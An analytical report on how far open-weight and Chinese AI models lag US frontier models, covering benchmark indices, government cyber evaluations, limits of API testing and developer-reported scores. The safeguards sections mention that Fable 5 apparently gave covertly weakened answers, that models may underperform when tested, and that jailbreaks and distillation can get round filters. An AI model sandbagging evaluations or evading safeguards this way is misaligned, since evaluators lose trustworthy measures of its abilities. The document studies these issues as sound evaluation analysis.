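A third calculation gives a slightly longer lag of about seven months. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make a similar advance, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Four months is therefore a low estimate of the lag on this index, and six or seven is nearer the middle.

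The choice of index can matter even more. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 calculated that it lagged American models by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The ECI figure was preliminary and relied partly on Moonshot's own scores. The blogger noted that tests of agents and short programming tasks make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, and that Kimi K3 was good at those. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was behind a seven-month-old American model, and UK AISI and CAISI found it well below the newest models at hacking.

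All of these lags give the age of the closed model that an open or Chinese one has just matched. A government deciding how quickly to strengthen its networks needs a forecast of when a rival will match what the best model can do today. Scaling01 extended the Chinese trend to Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score and got a date of March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave the model to selected partners. The margin of error put that lag between about nine and 14 months.

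### Why the estimates differ

Other groups have measured the lag with different tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matched open models with closed ones that performed about as well on its hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that Epoch made using a cyber version of the ECI. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) averaged scores on four tests of long tasks in software, research and office work, and measured how long open models took to overtake two particular closed models.

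| Source | Date | Tests | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI | Best available each day, January to May | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | 15 benchmarks, public and private | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | 70 hacking tasks and several cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Four tests of long tasks | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
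| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

CAISI's six-month figure is the time between GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2, two models it judged about equally capable. Cloutier and colleagues used different tests and found that GLM-5.2 was the open model that overtook GPT-5.2, which makes CAISI's pairing more credible.

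Raschka's figure is the shortest partly because it concerns a newer and stronger model and partly because of the first-crossing rule. The index probably matters too. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by Raschka's method when its weights came out, which is between scaling01's two results for the same model.

In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, a difference that is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may understate the lag, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. But private tests can exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Some makers of closed models have also had access to supposedly private questions.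 The true lag on unfamiliar problems is probably longer than four to six months, though eight to ten may be too high.

### The lag in hacking ability

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest suited a technically trained beginner, and the hardest required more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty.

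GLM-5.2 was further behind on cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 but then got no further, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

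The cyber ECI described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build an attack from a known flaw. Epoch AI took the scores from leaderboards, published charts and the developers' own reports. Some benchmarks allow one attempt and others count the best of eight or more. Epoch AI also adjusted some scores for tasks that no model could complete. On ExploitGym, for instance, it treated 65 percent as a perfect result because many of the flaws do not allow a full attack.

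An index made of such mixed material is bound to be imprecise. Epoch AI used it to estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a margin of error from three to 13 months. The estimated lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 probably has a wide margin of error too. That lag is compatible with AISI's range of four to seven months, especially as the cyber ECI concentrates on building attacks, where GLM-5.2 had been weak.

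UK AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro soon did, matching Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three new cyber ranges. Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. But Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, which selected partners had been using since 7 April. Measured from that date, open models took about seven months to reach roughly the same level. This was shorter than the 11 months that scaling01 had forecast for general ability, though the cyber ranges test only one kind of skill.

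### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast with each new generation of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to overtake o1-preview, which began the generation trained to reason at length, and 4.8 months to overtake Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the generation built for long independent tasks. The second figure would be six months if they had instead chosen GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. They also acknowledge that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

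AISI likewise found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months it had been for most of 2025. But Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from three months to four, and in the comparison of 17 benchmarks the gap had been growing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On scaling01's projections, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but would never catch up on the ECI. It is unclear whether the gap is closing, because these changes are mostly a month or two and choosing a different rule or index can shift the result by at least as much.

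### Models that outsiders have not tested

Every method needs a test score for each model, so none can include a model that nobody outside its developer has tested. Nearly all the figures therefore compare public models. Mythos Preview is a partial exception because CAISI tested it and Epoch AI included it in the cyber index, although the public could not use it. But including a model that is far ahead does not change a backward-looking lag until an open model comes close to it.

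The dates have the same limitation, because they record when companies released their models and not when they finished them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If L is the measured lag, and the leader and the follower held their finished models back for h₁ and h₂ days, the lag between the dates on which they finished is L + h₁ − h₂. Take the 64 days between Claude Fable 5.1 and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Anthropic had held its model back for 90 days and Moonshot had not waited at all, Moonshot would really have been 154 days behind. If Moonshot had been the one to wait 90 days, it would have finished first, by 26 days. (Both delays are invented for the example.)

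A lag between Chinese and American companies does not measure the gap between their governments either, because no index covers a government's secret models, and a government can use foreign models.

If the tests are sound, the measured lag limits how far the Chinese government can be behind the public frontier. If the best downloadable Chinese model matches an American model from three months ago, the government need be no more than three months behind that frontier. But either state may have better models than the public ones, so the lag doesn't limit how far ahead of the other's best system either state's could be.

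## What can outsiders learn from an API or a product?

Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Until it did, anyone who wanted to examine the model had to use Moonshot's service, as customers of a closed model always must. Outsiders who want to study the strongest American models for themselves depend almost entirely on services that the developers run, can change at any time and can refuse to provide.

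### What a customer can measure

Customers can run most kinds of capability test on a model, because they can send it a question or a task and get back an answer. Before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, a customer could have repeated the public tests through the API, though not Moonshot's in-house ones. Maier's claim after the launch that nobody outside Moonshot could check the model's scores until the weights came out therefore seems too pessimistic.

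Customers can also time the answers and find the model's limits. Moonshot advertises that Kimi K3.1 Pro can handle a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. A customer can check this by submitting a very long document and asking about details deep inside it. The company also sells a version that runs two to three times faster.

Prices are public, but the price per token can mislead because some models use many more tokens than others for the same work. In July 2026 AISI calculated that 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 71-fold difference. On tasks that both models always solved, the cost per task was $12.50 and $0.28, a 45-fold difference. The cost per task matters more to a state because it determines how much work a rival can afford to give its models. But a company may sell below cost to win customers, so prices are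 only a rough guide to a model's running cost and size.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, when outsiders could still use the model only as a hosted service. They tested its hacking ability on ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 had ten attempts at the network, each limited to 100 million tokens.

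| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome ExploitBench measures, means that the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws, which rules out a success rate close to the leading models' rate of about one in two, at least for V8. The result does not prove that Kimi K3 could never do it, because a model with a 7 percent chance on each flaw would still fail on all 41 about one time in 20.

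It is harder to say how far behind Kimi K3 was in time, because the agencies did not name the leading American models, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Without names, there are no release dates to compare. The American models averaged 76 percent, well above the 57 percent that Mythos Preview scored when CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, so the group may include newer models, or the agencies may have used different settings.

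Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, but even one success shows that the model can carry out the full attack. If the true rate is 10 percent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Attacking a real company would be harder, since The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

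The hosting arrangements limited the agencies' testing, so they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models. That margin covers only the luck involved in attempting 41 tasks, and doesn't account for the possibility that Kimi K3 might have been better at other kinds of hacking, such as finding flaws. AISI planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on other open models once it could download the weights.

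### Did the token limit hold Kimi K3 back?

Some security specialists objected that Kimi K3 uses an unusually large number of tokens and may have reached the token limit in The Last Ones while it was still making progress. They added that AISI counts text the model rereads from a stored copy toward that limit, so the model reaches it much sooner than in tests that exclude such text. AISI had acknowledged that its set-up probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had not tried to tune it for them.

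The usual reply is that AISI counts tokens the same way for every model, and that the leading models also get further with more tokens. A higher limit would therefore probably raise all the scores without closing the gap. The token limit also would not explain the result on ExploitBench, a separate test.

This reply is a better defense of the ranking than of the score. A state that wants to know the most a rival's model can do learns little from a test with equal token limits, since the rival can spend as much as it likes. Equal token limits also don't mean equal spending. At AISI's prices, one attempt at The Last Ones with Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is best read as what it could do within the token limit.

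### What stands between the customer and the model

Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. American services interfere much more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, is the public version of Mythos 5, which only selected users can access. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, automated filters called classifiers check every request, along with any files and search results the model reads. They look for offensive hacking, much of biology, attempts to copy the model by distillation, and some work on building frontier AI.

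In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers most of the blocked requests and the customer sees a notice. Through the API, the customer gets a refusal unless they have set up another model to answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the trouble this caused for independent testers. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent. The weaker Opus 4.8 sometimes took over halfway through a task, and only a separate log recorded the switch, so a tester who did not check the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

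The testing firm Vals AI gave Fable 5 two scores on the science test GPQA Diamond. Fable 5 ranked second with 93.2 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that filters had blocked, and 94th with 55.6 percent when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. The difference of 37.6 points is the share of the test that the filters blocked and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Opus 4.8 gets about 91 percent of GPQA Diamond right, so if the blocked questions were of average difficulty, the filters blocked about 41 percent of the test and Fable 5 got about 95 percent of the rest right. Only the 95 percent estimate describes Fable 5 working alone, and it covers only the questions that the filters let through.

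Competitors have the same difficulty. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* compares Moonshot's model with "Claude Fable 5 (max, w/ fallback)", so the comparison was with a mixture of two Anthropic models.

Outsiders can't always tell when a provider has limited a model's answers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to certain requests about building frontier AI, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page document and reversed it within days, after protests. It had estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03 percent of traffic, so an ordinary test would hardly have registered it. But a rival testing whether Fable 5 could speed up AI research would have encountered it and might have concluded that the model was bad at such work. Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs,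 explained in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. A model may also perform below its ability when it is being tested, because of either the model itself or its provider.

A provider could also answer with a stronger model than the one it advertises. The answers would still show what the provider can do, unless the stronger model belongs to someone else. A company could in principle pass difficult questions to a foreign competitor's API and sell the answers as its own. A provider can't substitute another model in this way when testers run downloaded weights on their own machines.

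### Changes and limits

A service can change while its name stays the same. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered the biology requests that the filters blocked. By the time Anthropic published *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the newer Opus 5 answered them instead. Anthropic updated the biology filter on its own platforms on 6 August 2026, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow, so for a while customers of different companies could get different answers from the same model. If a tester finds that Fable 5 has improved at biology since June, the cause may be a better substitute model or a filter that blocks fewer requests.

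Usage caps can also distort a test. Anthropic tells developers that the API returns a refusal if the substitute model is overloaded or the customer has used up their allowance for it. A tester could record this as a failure by the model, but the API gives a reason for each refusal, so testers can separate these cases from wrong answers.

### Who is allowed to use it

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Service resumed on 1 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check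 their users' nationality. A state that relies on a rival's commercial service for intelligence could therefore lose access suddenly, quite possibly during a crisis.

A customer's identity can also affect what they get. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes programmes that give vetted organisations fewer restrictions on hacking or biology. It adds that the company considers "account trust signals" when refining its safeguards. An intelligence service working through a front company would probably see a more restricted version than an American security firm does.

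These barriers may not keep a determined rival out. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers. If he is right, Moonshot obtained large numbers of those answers despite Anthropic's filters against distillation. It would have had to work fast, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days in total when Kimi K3 launched. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly at hacking, because Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking out of the answers. Nobody has shown this, and Moonshot may have just spent less effort on hacking.

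### Why government testers want the safeguards off

UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. Otherwise they would mostly have measured the safeguards. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of questions on biology and cybersecurity, so a tester using the public service would learn almost nothing about the model's ability in the two subjects that worry governments most.

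CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards agency. Developers often give it models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and its agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

All this depends on the developers' consent. An American company has no reason to give a Chinese ministry an unfiltered model that can build cyberattacks, and after the events of June it could expect Washington to block any attempt to do so. American testers can examine their own country's models without filters, and they could measure Kimi K3's hacking ability through a hosted service because its safeguards did not block the tests. Chinese testers can buy only the filtered versions of American models. A customer of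 the public services could not expect to reproduce the 76 percent that the leading American models averaged on ExploitBench.

A rival could try to jailbreak a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Washington cited fear of jailbreaking as its reason for the June restrictions. A successful jailbreak would show some of what the model can do, but a failed attempt would reveal nothing about its hacking ability. The rival could also infer hacking ability from skills that the filters don't block. Moonshot found that its model became better at hacking as it received more general training, so a service that excels at programming probably uses a model that could attack software well, though the rival could only guess how well.

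### Launches, revenue and usage

A widely used product is evidence of reliability, which benchmarks measure poorly because they are small. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row, but ExploitBench has only 41 tasks. A popular product handles far more than 3,000 requests a day, on work that no test designer chose, and when it goes wrong its customers post complaints that a rival can read without an account. Goldman reports that earlier in 2026 a wave of developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse.

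Sustained use also shows that a developer can serve a model to many people at once, at a speed and price they accept. A state that wanted to use AI throughout its armed forces or economy would need the same ability, which a high benchmark score does not demonstrate.

However, products appear after the capability does. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026, and 63 days later the general public got Fable 5, its first model of that class. Revenue comes later still, because customers need time to test a new model and build it into their work.

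Usage and revenue can also change for reasons unrelated to capability. Public use of Fable 5 fell to zero for almost three weeks in June, though the model's capability did not change. A cheap model may have more users than a more capable one. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, before Fable 5 was on sale, and such a valuation is largely a bet on future profits.

A successful product also does not show what the developer's government can do with it. Bove reports that the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in 2026 after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A rival that judged American military AI by Anthropic's sales would have missed that dispute.

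## Can a developer's own benchmark scores and technical reports be trusted?

A developer usually announces a new model with a table of benchmark scores, sometimes weeks before outsiders can test the model properly. If the developer never releases the model, the table may be the only evidence of what the model can do. Accurate scores that give a false impression are a more common problem than invented scores, which would be risky to publish for a model that anyone can download. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models according to the scores that DeepSeek published in spring 2026, but about eight months behind according to CAISI's tests. Yet CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on the one test it repeated as a check.

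### How an accurate score can mislead

A developer can run many tests and publish only the flattering results. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but one or the other typically leads by about 5 points on any single test. If a developer runs 20 such tests and publishes the eight on which its model did best, its model will appear to lead by nearly 5 points on average, even though every published score is correct. Readers rarely learn which tests the developer left out. They can look for tests that were in the previous model's report but are missing from the new one, but a developer may also drop a test because it has become too easy.

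Models can also score higher because they saw the test material in training, which researchers call contamination, and this can affect even tests with new questions. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Pogorelec, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The planted flaws were new, but a model that remembers the original program can presumably spot what has changed. In some runs the remembered code provided an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found, so it is unclear how many runs would have failed without it. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is in the model's memory. Irregular has seen closed models do the same. An attacker would have this advantage against real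 open-source software too, so the scores mainly overstate what the model could do to software it has never seen, such as a rival's military systems.

The best-known case of tuning a model to a leaderboard is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 Meta announced the open-weight model with a score that put it second on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers to the same question. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an experimental chat version, which it had tuned for conversation and did not release. When the Arena's operators ranked the version that people could download, it came 32nd. They said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the model on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times*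 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored close to the best American models. In *Import AI 465*, Clark wrote that he thought Moonshot might have tuned the model to popular benchmarks in a way that made it worse at other things. He gave no test results to support this, and he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

A benchmark score can depend as much on the tools and token budget as on the model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures hacking ability by how long human experts need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.1 hours. When the testers had it retry the tasks it had failed, now with a budget of 10 million tokens, its score rose to 10.5 hours. Some of that increase probably came from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens, because a model that fails a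 task once may succeed the next time.

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, the page of results and instructions that accompanies the weights, contains a less obvious example. On ExploitGym, a test with 869 attack-building tasks, Z.ai set time limits and calculated each model's time from its typical speed, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. A two-hour limit therefore allowed GLM-5.3 up to about 830,000 tokens and Kimi K3 about 290,000. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 36. With six hours, or up to about 860,000 tokens, Kimi K3 solved 70. So GLM-5.3 solved almost three times as many tasks in the same time, but only one and a half times as many with a similar number of tokens. Both comparisons are reasonable, since speed matters to an attacker, but only readers of the footnotes would know how much the difference depended on speed.

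Giving a model several attempts at each task also raises its score. Moonshot's score of 90.5 percent for the uncut version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is based on three attempts per task. If attempts are independent and the model has the same probability p of solving each task in one attempt, its expected score with three attempts is 1 − (1 − p)³, so 90.5 percent would correspond to about 54 percent with one attempt. If instead the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, it would also score 90.5 percent with one attempt. The actual single-attempt score must be between 54 and 90.5 percent. The three-attempt score is more relevant to an attacker who can retry without being noticed, while the single-attempt score is more relevant to one who has only one chance.

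A developer can also test several versions of a model and report only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

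CAISI calculated the two-month figure from DeepSeek's published scores, which put V4 Pro roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both released about two months earlier. CAISI then ran its own tests on nine benchmarks in five subjects. The table shows the percentage each model got right. GPT-5.5 was the strongest American model in the comparison, and GPT-5.4 mini was a small, cheap one.

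| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 | 92 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 | 87 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 74 | 72 | 79 | 74 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74 | 79 | 81 | 73 |
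| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting software | 44 | 60 | 78 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 | – |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32 | 46 | 71 | 32 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched or slightly outscored Opus 4.6 on the five mathematics and science tests, as DeepSeek's own figures had suggested. It trailed by an average of about 16 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 were the only held-out benchmarks. CAISI averaged all its results by the item response method and found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

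Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could the kind of task. PortBench and the hacking puzzles require a model to work through many steps using software tools, and DeepSeek may have put less effort into training for that. V4 Pro did nearly as well as Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test that also requires many steps, which makes contamination somewhat more plausible. CAISI's results don't settle the question, but either way, DeepSeek's scores poorly predicted how the model would do on unfamiliar work.

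The eight-month figure also depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI weights all five subjects equally. Its overall estimate drew on 16 benchmarks, but if it had used only the nine in the table, the three on which V4 Pro did badly would make up half of the total, because abstract reasoning and hacking have only one test each. Weighting every test equally would reduce the share of those three to a third and probably shorten the estimated lag. Weighting subjects equally is a sensible default, but a government worried about cyberattacks has no particular reason to count school mathematics as much as hacking.

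### Should anyone trust CAISI instead?

Because PortBench is private, outsiders cannot look for faulty questions or check whether the test suits some models better than others. Readers have to trust CAISI on a test that shows one of the largest gaps. The questions may also be better protected from DeepSeek than from the makers of closed models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on cloud machines under its own control, whereas the makers of closed models normally receive every question a tester asks. ARC-AGI-2's questions are only "semi-private" for a similar reason, since a few outside companies may have seen them.

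CAISI also belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in American companies selling more AI than Chinese ones. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance. CAISI's choice of what to report can look political too. Its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking included two findings that a buyer might want to know but that don't measure capability: the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and few people had downloaded it.

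On 23 April 2026, eight days before CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the White House argued in a memorandum that models made by unauthorised distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. CAISI's results fit that description. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a post by security researchers, quotes the memorandum and disputes it. The researchers' own private test asked models to find and exploit flaws that the researchers had discovered themselves, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on it. Private tests therefore do not always favour American models, although this one is as hard for outsiders to check as PortBench.

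CAISI has some good answers. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have dropped the tests on which DeepSeek did well. But it had tested Chinese models before and would have had some idea of where they were weak when it chose the benchmarks. CAISI also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that it had not accidentally impaired the model's performance. As with GLM-5.2, the matching score is weaker evidence that the set-up was sound for long tasks, but a poor set-up for those would not explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of short puzzles and comes from an independent foundation.

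CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared their costs, and reported that Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test.

The best support for CAISI's estimate comes from Britain, though only for hacking. By Clark's account, V4 Pro scored between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on UK AISI's 70 narrow tasks, which puts it about five to eight months behind. In a simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. The British tests are private too, and the British government is hardly neutral between Washington and Beijing. But two agencies using different tests seem unlikely to make the same mistake, and both sets of results contradict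 the two-month figure. China could settle the question for itself by running V4 Pro on its own agencies' tests, although the filters on American services would make hacking ability hard to compare.

### Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was the best available model at finding flaws and more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at building attacks from them. For the second claim, it reported 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, the test built on 41 V8 flaws. CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute later ran the same test. The table shows average scores per flaw, out of 16, from Z.ai and 日本時事新聞.

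| Tester | How the tester scored each flaw | Score out of 16 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Everything achieved across three versions of the test | 8.70 | 54.4 |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts | About 9.8 | About 61 |
| Japan's institute, first try | One attempt | 0.61 | 3.8 |
| Japan's institute, after changing its set-up | One attempt | 8.34 | 52.1 |

The first Japanese result put GLM-5.3 well below GLM-5.2, which had scored 2.80, and would have made Z.ai's claim look absurd. The institute found from its logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. ExploitBench gives no credit for a working attack unless the model submits it. The institute then changed three settings that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it and whether its reasoning mode was on. After that, GLM-5.3 submitted something for every task, and its score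 rose almost fourteenfold. The institute could not say which change had made the difference.

Without Z.ai's figure and other reports of the model's ability, the Japanese testers might have concluded that GLM-5.3 was a step backwards. Independent tests are not automatically better than a developer's own. A developer has reason to exaggerate, but an outsider knows less about how to run the model and is more likely to get a low score by mistake. When their results disagree, it makes sense to check the outsider's logs for mistakes before accusing the developer of lying.

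With the set-up corrected, the Japanese score is close to Z.ai's, even though the model had only one attempt at each flaw. CAISI's score is higher. The corrected Japanese tests also support the improvement over GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 gained control of what V8 would execute next on eight flaws, and GLM-5.2 did so on none. CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32 percent, and Z.ai's table gives 32.2, so Z.ai does not seem to have understated its Chinese competitor's score to make itself look better.

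The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws cost $679 in usage fees and took about 74 hours. Any government could afford to repeat the test, and a company that publishes its model's weights should expect some to do so.

Z.ai's claim about finding flaws has weaker support. On CyberGym, Z.ai reported 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 and 83.6 percent for the two strongest American models in its table. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the differences are too small to show which of the three is best. CyberGym also uses known flaws in open-source software, which makes Irregular's findings about memory a particular concern. The Japanese institute acknowledged that memory may have helped on ExploitBench as well, because analyses and working attacks for some of the V8 flaws were already public when Z.ai trained the model.

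News coverage can overstate what a developer's figures show. On launch day, an Axios headline described GLM-5.3 as nearly as good at hacking as American AI. That was true of finding flaws, but in Z.ai's own table the two best American models scored 78.0 and 76.5 percent on ExploitBench, more than 20 points above GLM-5.3.

### What technical reports contain and leave out

A good report lets readers work out what a score means. Z.ai's model card gives the software, time limits and number of attempts for most of its 16 benchmarks. Outside organisations ran three of the benchmarks, so readers don't have to rely on Z.ai alone for those scores. Z.ai also discloses in the footnotes that it replaced some of the anti-cheating checks on two benchmarks because the original checks had flagged legitimate work. The change may well have been justified, but it meant that Z.ai decided what counted as cheating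 in tests of its own model.

The model card discloses little about what Z.ai tried and did not publish. It does not list unsuccessful training runs, internal versions of the model or benchmarks on which GLM-5.3 did badly. It attributes the improvement to post-training but does not explain what training data produced it.

American developers of closed models tend to disclose more about a model's risks than about how they built it. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training methods from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety, and the leading American companies have mostly kept such details secret since. They now publish long documents called system cards, which focus on whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, how well its safeguards work, and whether it deceives its users. Some also report what outside testers found. Rivals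 can learn a lot from system cards. Anthropic, for example, disclosed Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research in one that ran to 319 pages. Chinese developers of open-weight models usually describe the architecture and training in more detail but write less about dangerous abilities.

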